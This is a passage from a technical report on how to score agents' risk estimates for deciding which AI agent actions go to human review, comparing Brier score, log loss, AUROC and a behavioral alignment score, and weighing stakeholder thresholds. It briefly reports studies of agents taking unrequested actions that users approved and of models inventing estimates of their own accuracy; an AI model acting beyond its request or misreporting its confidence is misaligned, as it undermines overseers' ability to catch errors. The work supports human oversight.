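The same thing can happen with a single prediction. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) describes an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. If the event is an agent's error, the 0% forecast leads to the wrong decision at thresholds below 10%, and the 25% forecast does so between 10% and 25%. The 25% forecast scores worse because its range is wider and lies at higher thresholds, where a needless review wastes more. But an overseer with a p_t of 5% should prefer the 25% forecast, because it leads to the right decision at that threshold.

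### Other weights: log loss and AUROC

Log loss is another common measure of stated probabilities. It is −ln p for a wrong action and −ln(1 − p) for a right one. It also adds up regret over all thresholds, but multiplies the regret at each by 1/(c(1 − c)). For a wrong action, the factor 1 − c cancels, leaving

∫ from p to 1 of (1/c) dc = −ln p.

Log loss gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 50%, about 21 to 5% and about 101 to 1%. Thresholds from 1% to 10% together have slightly more weight than those from 50% to 90%. Log loss therefore depends much more than the Brier score on decisions where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. B-recalibrated and C have almost the same log loss, 0.190 and 0.187, but C's Brier score is about a fifth lower.

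For calibrated scores, AUROC can also be written in terms of average regret, a result Flores and colleagues credit to the statistician David Hand in 2009. The average is taken over thresholds equal to the risks the score assigns, each weighted by how often it occurs. For B-recalibrated, 70% of the weight falls on a threshold of 1%. For C, 94% falls on 4.6%. AUROC therefore tests the two scores under different assumptions about how bad each kind of error is, and neither set of assumptions comes from the overseer. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC mainly for cases where the number of items that can be flagged is limited and the limit varies, such as when reviewers can check only so many actions a day. In those cases, the order of the scores matters more than a threshold based on how bad each error is.

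### Averages over implausible thresholds

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) shows that the Brier score can favour the wrong test. In its main example, cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is fairly harmless. One test finds 95% of the cases but also flags half of the other patients. A second finds only half of the cases but wrongly flags just 5% of the others. The Brier score favours the second test, although the first is more useful here because it misses fewer cases.

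The first test is clearly better for this purpose. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is 0.169, compared with 0.098 for the second. But its Brier score is much worse (0.41 against 0.14) if a positive result counts as a 100% risk and a negative one as zero. Using the observed risk for each result instead narrows the gap to 0.139 against 0.117, but the first test still scores worse. Operating on nobody also has a much better Brier score (0.20) than operating on everybody (0.80), although operating on everybody is the better default at a 5% threshold.

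Flores and colleagues attribute these results to the range of the average. The Brier score gives the same weight to a threshold of 80% as to one of 5%, and no surgeon would wait for an 80% risk before removing the nodes. They propose averaging regret only over a plausible range, from a to b. An evaluator doesn't need to calculate the regret at every threshold, because a modified Brier score gives the same result in four steps:

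1. Raise every stated risk below a to a, and lower every one above b to b.
2. Calculate the Brier score with these clipped risks.
3. Subtract the Brier score of a perfect forecast clipped in the same way.
4. Divide by b − a, and halve the result to get the average regret.

The published formula omits a division by two. Suppose the thresholds range from 1% to 15%, and an action with a stated risk of 4.6% turns out wrong. The squared error is 0.954², compared with 0.85² for a perfect forecast clipped to 15%. Dividing the difference by the width of the range, 0.14, and then by two gives 0.67. A direct calculation gives the same result. About three quarters of the thresholds are above 4.6%, and the average loss from missing the error at those thresholds is about 0.9, so the average loss over the whole range is about 0.67.

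Flores and colleagues recalculated the example from Assel and colleagues for thresholds between 5% and 20%, and the sensitive test had the lowest average regret. The full ranking matched the ranking by net benefit at 5%, except for operating on everybody, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

The recalculation doesn't settle every case. Assel and colleagues also compared a model that overstates risk with one that understates it. The model that overstates risk had the higher net benefit at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, despite a worse Brier score. In the version by Flores and colleagues, the model that understates risk does at least as well at all three thresholds, so the two sets of simulated data must differ. In the original figures, the model that overstates risk has lower regret at all three thresholds, so it would probably also have the better Brier score if the score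 were limited to that range.

Assel and colleagues had not ruled out such a solution. They accept the Brier score as a general measure of predictions and say they did not examine versions that weight the two kinds of error differently.

### How the range changes the choice

The table gives the average regret of the four invented scores over all thresholds, over thresholds from 1% to 15%, and over thresholds from 2% to 25%, the range covered by this report's earlier cost examples.

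| Score | All thresholds | 1% to 15% | 2% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| B | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| B-recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

C is best on average over all thresholds, but B-recalibrated is best in both narrower ranges. The second range extends past the crossing point at 15%, but B-recalibrated's advantage below that point outweighs C's advantage above it. With a lower limit of 1%, C would have the lower average only if the upper limit were above about 45%. An overseer therefore doesn't need precise limits to choose between the two.

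Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but different guidelines set the risk threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared two logistic regression models with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The version of XGBoost trained with an internal threshold of 2% had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the other three models. But its average regret between thresholds of 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower than theirs.

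Selecting by AUROC would have led to a different choice again, because the logistic model that included breast density scored highest (0.606) and the modified XGBoost model came third (0.591). Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the limits didn't affect the modified model's lead, but its regret rose steeply at higher thresholds. The modified model would therefore be a poor choice for a treatment that makes sense only at high risk.

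A bounded score also misses some differences between estimates. Over the range from 1% to 15%, a stated risk of 20% counts the same as one of 90%, because both lead to a review at every threshold in the range. Honest estimates still get the best expected score, but so do some dishonest ones. These don't change the decisions of a gate with a threshold in the range, but they could mislead a reviewer who uses the number to decide which actions to check first.

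### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) applies averaging over thresholds to language models. Its Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) models a user who accepts an answer if its confidence score is at least t and otherwise abstains. Accepting a right answer scores 1, accepting a wrong one scores −t/(1 − t), and abstaining scores 0.

This is a form of net benefit measured from the default of reviewing everything. A minimum confidence of t is the same as a risk threshold of 1 − t. Letting an action run saves one review. If the action is wrong, it also causes a loss worth 1/(1 − t) reviews, so the net loss is t/(1 − t) reviews. At any one threshold, the result is the net number of reviews saved per action.

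To average over all values of t, let s be the stated confidence. The user accepts the answer whenever t is between 0 and s. A right answer earns 1 at each of these thresholds, for a total of s. A wrong answer earns

−∫ from 0 to s of t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

The BAS is the mean score over all answers. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.4 at 90%, and −3.6 at 99%. If an answer has confidence s and a true probability p of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s equals p, so reporting the true probability is the best strategy, as it is under the Brier score and log loss.

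But BAS penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, while log loss and the Brier score treat them alike. Suppose a model gives one right and one wrong answer. Its log loss and Brier score are the same whether it states 99.9% or 0.1% confidence in both. Its BAS is −2.45 in the first case and about zero in the second, because almost every user would abstain from both answers at 0.1% confidence.

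### Results on twelve models

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok-3 (all now old), to answer questions and state their confidence. The tests were SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). Every model had a positive BAS on MedQA, between 0.39 and 0.76, and a negative one on SimpleQA, between −0.48 and −3.86. On SimpleQA, a user would have done better, on average over all thresholds, to ignore these models' answers than to use their stated confidence to decide which to accept.

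Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium scored almost the same on SimpleQA by the usual measures. Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly and Mistral 20.2%, and their ECEs were 68.1% and 68.8%. They also ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, as measured by the error rate averaged over levels of coverage (0.75 and 0.74). But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Wu and colleagues found that Llama had stated nearly 100% confidence in more of its wrong answers. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 95% to 99.9% adds only about five percentage points to its calibration gap, but lowers its BAS contribution from −2.0 to −5.9.

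Log loss would probably have shown much of the same problem. It correlated closely with BAS across all models and tests, because the models were mostly overconfident and both measures contain the term ln(1 − s) for wrong answers.

Isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 graded answers, reduced Llama's ECE on SimpleQA to 1.5% and raised its BAS from −2.97 to 0.024. A constant confidence of 19.4% would have a BAS of 0.020. Recalibration therefore removed the harm from overconfidence without making the scores much more useful than the constant score A. The other four models that Wu and colleagues recalibrated also ended up with a BAS close to that of a constant score. For one of them, 50 graded answers worked about as well as 1,000, which makes sense if recalibration mainly required estimating how often the model was right.

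### What the averages hold fixed

Flores and colleagues object that an average of net benefit has no clear meaning. Net benefit counts every caught error as 1. But if an error causes the same loss at every threshold, catching one saves 1 − c, which is 0.95 at a threshold of 5% and 0.5 at 50%. Averaging net benefit over the two thresholds treats these savings as equal.

BAS instead uses the effort of one review as its unit. This suits cases like the live database and its test copy, where p_t varies only with the harm an error can do. If p_t varies because some reviewers are busier or more expensive, the loss from an error stays fixed, so averaging regret is more appropriate.

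Each measure can be written as a weighted sum of regret over thresholds, with weights that differ from measure to measure. BAS weights regret by 1/c and subtracts the sum from the share of right actions. The table applies four such measures to the two invented scores, using all thresholds from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Weight on regret | Weight at 5% relative to 50% | B-recalibrated | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
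| Average net benefit (higher is better) | 1/(1 − c) | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 2 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 5 | 0.190 | 0.187 |
| BAS (higher is better) | 1/c | 10 | 0.782 | 0.764 |

As the weight on low thresholds increases, C's advantage shrinks, and under BAS the order reverses. Anyone averaging over thresholds should therefore decide which costs are fixed and which thresholds are plausible before looking at any results. Otherwise they could choose whichever measure favours the score they already prefer.

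### Near-certain errors

The other main objection to BAS is that a few errors can decide the result. A right answer adds at most 1, but the penalty for a wrong one grows without limit as its confidence approaches 100%. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the penalty to about 8.2. Even so, one error at the cap cancels out about eight right answers given with the same confidence.

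*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* shows how much this can matter for agents. The study collected 975 agent runs on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of business tasks that require many tools, and had another model read each run. In one method, the model stated its confidence that the run had succeeded. In another, it made ten separate true-or-false judgements, and the share of "true" judgements was the confidence score.

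| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.57 |
| Share of ten judgements | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 | −13.72 |

The second method is slightly better by the first three measures but far worse by BAS. If all ten judgements are "true", the confidence is exactly 100%, and ln(1 − s) is infinite unless the confidence is capped just below that. An average of −13.72 would be impossible with the cap that Wu and colleagues used, so this study must have allowed confidence closer to 100%. Moving the cap from one in ten thousand below certainty to one in a trillion would change the penalty for a wrong answer from −8.2 to −26.6. The size of such a score therefore depends partly on the cap, which has nothing to do with the agent or its overseer.

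An overseer with a p_t of 5% who lets a wrong action run loses the equivalent of 19 reviews, whether the action's stated confidence was 96% or 100%. Much of the penalty for near-certain errors comes from thresholds far below 5%. Limiting the range of thresholds solves this problem for BAS, as it does for the Brier score. If the average leaves out risk thresholds below 1%, a wrong answer can subtract at most 3.6 before division by the width of the range. Wu and colleagues also describe a version with adjustable weights, but their examples for safety-critical uses put more weight on users who demand high confidence, which lowers GPT-4o's BAS on AIME from −5.06 to −13.61.

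*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* proposes a method that breaks the claim that a run succeeded into smaller claims, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them. The method had the highest BAS in the study on all three benchmarks: 0.37 for software repairs, 0.08 for EnterpriseOps-Gym and 0.14 for tasks that require specialised skills. But a constant confidence equal to the average success rate would have scored about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because calculating that constant requires graded runs and the method doesn't need any. Its AUROC on the three benchmarks was between 0.57 and 0.65, so its scores contain some information that a constant lacks. An overseer who already has graded runs could recalibrate the scores first, then check whether they beat the constant over the range of thresholds that matters.

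## Stakeholders with different thresholds

An agent's actions usually pass through one gate but affect several parties. The user who gave the agent its task loses time to every review. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, pays the reviewers. A security team is responsible for leaks and damaged systems. Third parties, such as customers whose records an agent deletes, can be harmed by errors but spend no time or money on reviews. All of them can apply the cost rule correctly and still arrive at different risk thresholds.

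Claude Code users can choose how closely to check the agent, but Anthropic lets administrators fix the default for a whole organisation, turn auto mode off, or forbid certain actions even when a user asks for them. When auto mode became the default on other plans in August 2026, enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

### Adding up the costs

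Suppose that three parties share the costs of an invented agent's reviews and errors as follows.

| Party | Cost of a review | Cost of an uncaught error | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Operator | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Third parties | 0 | 87 | 0% |
| All together | 5 | 100 | 5% |

Combining the three parties' costs gives a threshold of 5%, but averaging their separate thresholds gives 23%, because the average ignores how much each party has at stake. With B-recalibrated, a 5% gate sends 300 of the 1,000 invented actions to review, while a 23% gate sends only 100.

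The third parties' threshold is zero because they bear none of the burden of reviews, so for them any risk of error justifies one. It would be zero whether they lost 87 or 0.87 from an error. A threshold therefore depends on who bears the burden of review as well as on how bad an error is.

An operator can partly measure the entries in such a table, for example by timing its reviewers and estimating the cost of restoring a database. But it has to choose whether to count a customer's loss as heavily as its own, and an operator that counts only its own costs would set the gate at 50%.

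### Turning a statement into a threshold

Few people can express the harm of an error and the burden of a review in the same units. It is easier to ask how many needless reviews they would accept to stop one error. If they answer N, their threshold is a 1/(N + 1) risk of error, because at that risk there are on average N right actions for every wrong one. Someone who would accept 50 needless reviews has a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%.

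Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the same conversion to surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. They estimate that death or severe illness follows 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected cancers and 5% of needless operations. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the risk of death or severe illness by 80 percentage points, which is 16 times the 5% risk from a needless operation. The threshold for operating is therefore a cancer probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

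When stakeholders say how many needless reviews they would accept to catch one error, their answer has to refer to the least risky cases that would get a review, not to the average case. Suppose someone would accept 50. The safest 700 of the 1,000 invented actions under B-recalibrated contain only seven errors, so reviewing them takes 99 needless reviews per error caught, which is well over that limit. The average across all 1,000 actions is only nine (900 needless reviews for 100 errors), so someone thinking of the average might wrongly conclude that reviewing everything is acceptable. It would be clearer to ask whether they would review a batch of 51 similar actions knowing that exactly one was wrong.

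The more harm an error does, the lower the threshold, and irreversible errors lower it most. Suppose that restoring a deleted file from a backup takes as much effort as ten reviews, and losing it permanently is as bad as doing 500 reviews. With a reliable backup, the threshold is 10%. If the backup fails one time in ten, the expected loss is equivalent to 59 reviews and the threshold falls to 1.7%. With no backup, the threshold is 0.2%.

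The more harm reviews cause, the higher the risk of error needed to justify one. Wynants and colleagues note that needless referrals do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay patients who need treatment. Needless reviews of an agent's actions can similarly delay more urgent reviews.

### What doctors answer

Most research on eliciting thresholds comes from medicine, where the numbers people state have been a weak guide to their behaviour. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, asked 200 general practitioners (GPs) in England how many patients without cancer they would refer to find one with it. The median answer was 33, which implies a threshold of 2.9%, very close to the 3% in national guidance. But 17% of the GPs answered 90 or more, which implies a threshold of about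 1%. The scale stopped at 100, so it could not record thresholds much below 1%.

The GPs had already decided whether to refer the patients in nine written cases. Their ratings of how bad each kind of mistake would be predicted those decisions, but their answers to the numerical question did not. GPs who rated a missed cancer as much worse than a needless referral referred more, although the effect was small. The median difference between the two ratings, 65 points on a 100-point scale, corresponded to about a quarter of a step on a five-step scale of referral likelihood. Answers to the numerical question clustered near 20, 50 and the top of its scale, so many GPs may have been expressing a general attitude rather than an exact trade-off.

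The threshold people report also depends on how the question is worded. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) surveyed 313 Dutch GPs about acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*. For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% chose a maximum acceptable risk of a missed diagnosis between 0.1% and 1%. When asked instead how many needless referrals they would accept per case found, the GPs most often chose 10 to 25, which implies a threshold of 4% to 9%.

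The two answers could both hold if GPs had a very accurate test, because the average risk among patients sent home can be far below the threshold. Harskamp and colleagues say that GPs using clinical judgement alone would have to refer virtually everyone to keep missed cases below 1%. They conclude that science cannot settle which ratio is acceptable and that people outside medicine should join the discussion.

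One alternative is to ask stakeholders about regret. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) argue in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* that people's decisions often depart from the expected-value reasoning behind decision curves, and they use regret to connect that reasoning with intuition. A follow-up, *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, describes two scales from 0 to 100, one for the regret of wrongly doing nothing and one for the regret of acting needlessly, with different questions for patients and doctors.

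If the ratio of the two ratings gives the odds of the threshold, a security officer who rated a missed error at 98 and a needless review at 2 would have a threshold of 2%. Lowering the 2 to a 1 would cut the threshold to about 1%. Regret scales may therefore work better for moderate thresholds than for the very low ones that suit irreversible actions.

Because single answers are unreliable, Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for an upper and a lower bound. A security team that would accept between 20 and 200 needless reviews has a threshold between 0.5% and 4.8%. With B-recalibrated, the gate reviews the same 300 actions at any threshold from just above 1% to 15%, so the team only has to decide whether its threshold is below 1%. If it is, the team should review everything.

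### What users let agents do

Usage records are easier to collect than survey answers, but they do not show a threshold directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let all actions run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Their threshold may have risen, but they may also have come to think errors were less likely.

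A high approval rate doesn't show whether users read prompts carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. An attentive user would approve 97% of prompts if 3% of the actions were wrong, but a user who rarely read the prompts might approve just as many.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. An organisation that set its threshold from approval records could mistake its employees' fatigue for a willingness to take risks.

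### One gate for a user and a security team

Suppose a user considers an uncaught error as bad as five reviews, which gives a threshold of 20%, and a security team considers it as bad as 50, which gives a threshold of 2%. They share one gate based on B-recalibrated. The table shows the net benefit of three possible gates for each party.

| Gate | Reviews | Errors missed | Net benefit for the user | Net benefit for the security team |
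|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 20% | 100 | 37 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| Threshold of 2% | 300 | 7 | 0.041 | 0.089 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.082 |

The security team would rather review everything than accept the user's gate. The user would lose something under the security team's gate but would still prefer it to no gate.

The user and the security team disagree only about the 200 actions with a 15% risk, 30 of which are wrong. The user considers those 30 errors as bad as 150 reviews, fewer than the 200 reviews needed to catch them, while the security team considers them as bad as 1,500. The security team's gate therefore leaves the user worse off by the equivalent of 50 reviews, and the user's gate leaves the security team worse off by 1,300.

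An ordinary decision curve does not show this conflict. The curve for B-recalibrated is at 0.089 at 2%, but that value applies only if the gate also uses a 2% threshold. An evaluator can find the 0.062 only by keeping the user's gate fixed and weighing its results by the security team's threshold.

The user and the security team also prefer different scores when each can set its own gate. At the user's 20% threshold, C saves the equivalent of 10 reviews compared with B-recalibrated. At the security team's 2% threshold, a gate using C sends everything to review, and B-recalibrated saves the equivalent of 350 reviews compared with C.

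If the security team sets the threshold, however, the user should also prefer B-recalibrated, because C would send all 1,000 actions to review instead of 300. If the user sets it, the security team still prefers B-recalibrated, which misses 37 errors, compared with 43 for C. C is better only for a user who sets the threshold, and even then only slightly.

### Evaluating a gate when people disagree

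Both sides can check the measured numbers of reviews and missed errors on the same labelled actions. Combining those numbers into a single verdict requires deciding whose interests count and by how much. Evaluators can make that decision in several ways.

The most cautious approach is to report results separately for each stakeholder. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, recommend separate decision curves for groups with different thresholds, because the groups may also differ in their risks. In their example, one group has a threshold of 40% and the other 60%. Two models have nearly identical curves for the whole population, with the first model slightly ahead at both thresholds. Separate curves show that the second model is much worse than the first for the 40% group (0.143 against 0.202) but much better for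 the 60% group (0.191 against 0.140).

The same could happen if one team used an agent on live systems and another used it on test copies. A user and a security team judging the same actions can share data and need only separate weights. Reporting results separately avoids comparing one party's losses with another's, but leaves the organisation without a decision. Each group's curve is also based on fewer labelled actions.

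Stakeholders with different thresholds can choose the same score if it is best across the whole range of thresholds they consider plausible. The 2023 paper *Decision curve analysis* uses a range of 5% to 25% for prostate biopsies. Over a range of 2% to 20%, neither B-recalibrated nor C is best throughout, because their curves cross at 15%. An average such as the bounded Brier score would rank one above the other, but it assumes that each person's own threshold controls the gate, which is impossible when they share one gate. Someone also has to decide which views are too extreme to include.

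A weighted average can choose the shared gate, but the result depends on the unit. If an uncaught error counts the same for both sides, the user's gate is chosen only if the user has more than 72% of the weight. If a review counts the same instead, the user needs more than 96%. Exaggeration also gains a side more influence under the second unit. If a security team claimed that an uncaught error was as bad as 1,000 reviews instead of 50, its loss from each missed error would count 20 times as much. Under the first unit, the same claim would only lower the team's threshold from 2% to 0.1%, and the equally weighted average threshold would fall from 11% to about 10%.

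Another rule protects the worst-off party by choosing the gate that minimizes the largest loss to any party, compared with the gate that party would have chosen. Here it selects the security team's gate, because a loss of 50 reviews for the user is smaller than a loss of 1,300 for the team. This rule suits cases where a few people could suffer serious harm and had no say in using the agent. But one party with an extreme threshold can determine the outcome. If the security team claimed that an error was as bad as 1,000 reviews, the rule would send every action to review, and the user would lose the equivalent of 715 reviews.

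### Different thresholds for different actions

Some of these disagreements shrink if the gate has a separate threshold for each type of action. Suppose a fifth of the invented actions at every risk level are irreversible, and both sides agree that an error is as bad as 50 reviews for those actions and five reviews for the rest. The thresholds are then 2% and 20%.

| Gate on B-recalibrated | Reviews | Total cost, in reviews |
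|---|---|---|
| 20% for all actions | 100 | 618 |
| 2% for all actions | 300 | 398 |
| 2% for irreversible actions, 20% for the rest | 140 | 358 |

The mixed gate sends the 100 riskiest actions for review, but only the 40 irreversible actions from the group with a 15% risk. It has the lowest total cost and requires less than half as many reviews as the stricter single gate.

Practitioners already distinguish between types of permission. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% would never give it full control of a machine. Respondents were more divided on deletion. While 69% were less willing to allow it, only 23% would never allow it, so setting a separate threshold for each permission would not remove every disagreement.

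"Never" is also stricter than a risk threshold of zero, which would send every such action to a reviewer who could still approve it. A ban makes more sense if reviewers miss most errors. In auto mode, Anthropic bans sending code or secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides evidence against relying on action types alone. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four action types: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

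Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. About 60% of the unrequested actions in this group went through, nearly all after a participant had approved them. The rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than approving every action individually did, and 14.5 points fewer than an automated check did. The three designs differed in several ways, so the result cannot be attributed to the rules alone.

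Three of the four types included both requested and unrequested actions, so a rule for the whole type could not separate them. A risk score for each action might have helped, but Yan did not test that combination. Identifying the type automatically can also be hard, and a gate that mistakes a deletion for an edit would apply the wrong threshold. On 100 deliberately difficult tools in the study, a language model matched human labels for the main type of action 90% of the time and for the full set of labels 69% of the time.

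Separate thresholds also require a score calibrated for each type of action, which is hard to check for rare types. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude classified only 0.8% of nearly a million actions as irreversible. At that rate, a test sample of 1,000 actions would contain about eight, too few for a decision curve. But an overseer could review every irreversible action with only about eight reviews per 1,000 actions, and so may not need a score for them.

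### Limited review capacity

So far, the decision to review each action has been independent of the others. If reviewers can check only K actions a day, reviewing one means leaving out another, and the overseer needs to know which K are the riskiest. Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit at K for this situation, and show that it ranks models in the same order as two simpler measures: the share of the K reviewed cases that are errors, and the share of all errors that are among those K cases.

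The reason is that the number of needless reviews is now K minus the number of errors caught, TP. Substituting this into the formula gives

Net benefit = TP / (n × (1 − p_t)) − (K/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t).

For a given K and p_t, only TP differs between scores, so the score that catches the most errors is best for everyone, whatever their threshold. The table shows how many errors each invented score would catch on average, with ties broken at random.

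| Reviews available | B or B-recalibrated | C |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 38 | 57 |
| 100 | 63 | 59 |
| 300 | 93 | 68 |

C is better when reviewers can check fewer than about 93 actions, and either version of B is better above that. Recalibration makes no difference here. If the number of actions reviewers can check varies from day to day, AUROC is a reasonable summary.

With 100 reviews available, the user and the security team would both choose the 100 riskiest actions, so they have no reason to dispute the threshold. They would disagree about hiring more reviewers, because another 200 reviews would catch 30 more errors, which is worthwhile for the security team but not for the user. With 400 reviews available, even the security team should leave 100 unused, because reviewing an action with a 1% risk prevents an expected loss worth only half a review.

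Ranking by risk alone also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If they aren't, reviewers should rank actions by risk multiplied by harm. If one unit of harm equals the burden of one review, a 5% chance of a 200-unit error has an expected loss of 10 units, while a 60% chance of a five-unit error has an expected loss of three. An evaluator should then add up the harm prevented by the K reviews instead of counting the errors caught. People who disagree about the harm will again disagree about which actions to check first.

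Agents' actions also arrive one at a time, so reviewers cannot wait until evening to find the day's riskiest 100. They need a threshold, based on past scores, that will flag about 100 actions on a typical day. If 200 exceed it one day, the operator has to decide what happens to the 100 that reviewers can't check. Holding them delays the user, and letting them run puts the risk on whoever the errors would harm.

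## Who applies the score: the agent or a person

A software gate applies its threshold exactly. Often, though, the agent decides when to ask for help, or a person sees the score and decides what to do. In those cases, even a calibrated score with high resolution improves decisions only if the agent or person acts on it.

### The thresholds agents use by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured when eight language models, two from each of four families, escalate. The tasks came from four sets of recorded human decisions: whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher.

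In each test, the model first made a prediction from a description of the case and a hint, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The hints came from a simple statistical model and gave the accuracy of its rule, so the researchers could see how escalation changed with the stated accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and used it to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

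Under the cost rule, each of these accuracies implies how bad an error is relative to an escalation. A model that switches at 91% accuracy, or 9% risk, behaves as if an error were about 11 times as bad as an escalation.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
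| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

A figure above 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

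The prompts in this part of the experiment didn't specify how bad errors or escalations were, so none of these thresholds is a mistake. But if an operator replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, the agent's threshold would imply that an error is as bad as two escalations instead of 11.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. An overseer who checked only the averages for GPT-5-mini would find it well calibrated, with an estimate of 80% against an actual 78%, and would miss that its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of comments.

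### Telling the agent what an error costs

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, so the right rule was to escalate whenever accuracy was below 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice under this rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
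| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

In the first and third rows, the models are scored using a cost they weren't given, so the low figures are unsurprising. The second row is more worrying for Qwen, which was given the cost and the stated accuracy but hardly used them until it also reasoned. Even GPT-5-mini, at its best, chose wrongly about one time in eight, although the prompt supplied both numbers and it only had to multiply the error rate by four and check whether the result exceeded one.

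Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model on written calculations that used the accuracy in the hint to find the expected cost of an error, then compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly 100% of the time in almost every test, including on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

Without the hint, the fine-tuned model chose correctly about 84% of the time, but this overstates its ability. The model made up an estimate of its accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The tests used six ratios of error cost to escalation cost, from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50, the model should escalate if its accuracy is below 98%, so any estimate in its usual range leads it to escalate. At a ratio of 2, any estimate in that range leads it to act. The estimate matters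 most at a ratio of 4, where the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it the cost rule but not how to estimate its own risk. For most purposes, its made-up accuracy was no more useful than the constant score A.

### Stated confidence and actual decisions

An agent can also estimate its risk and then disregard the estimate. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions to answer or decline. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a stated penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and at 100 only if it is at least 99% confident.

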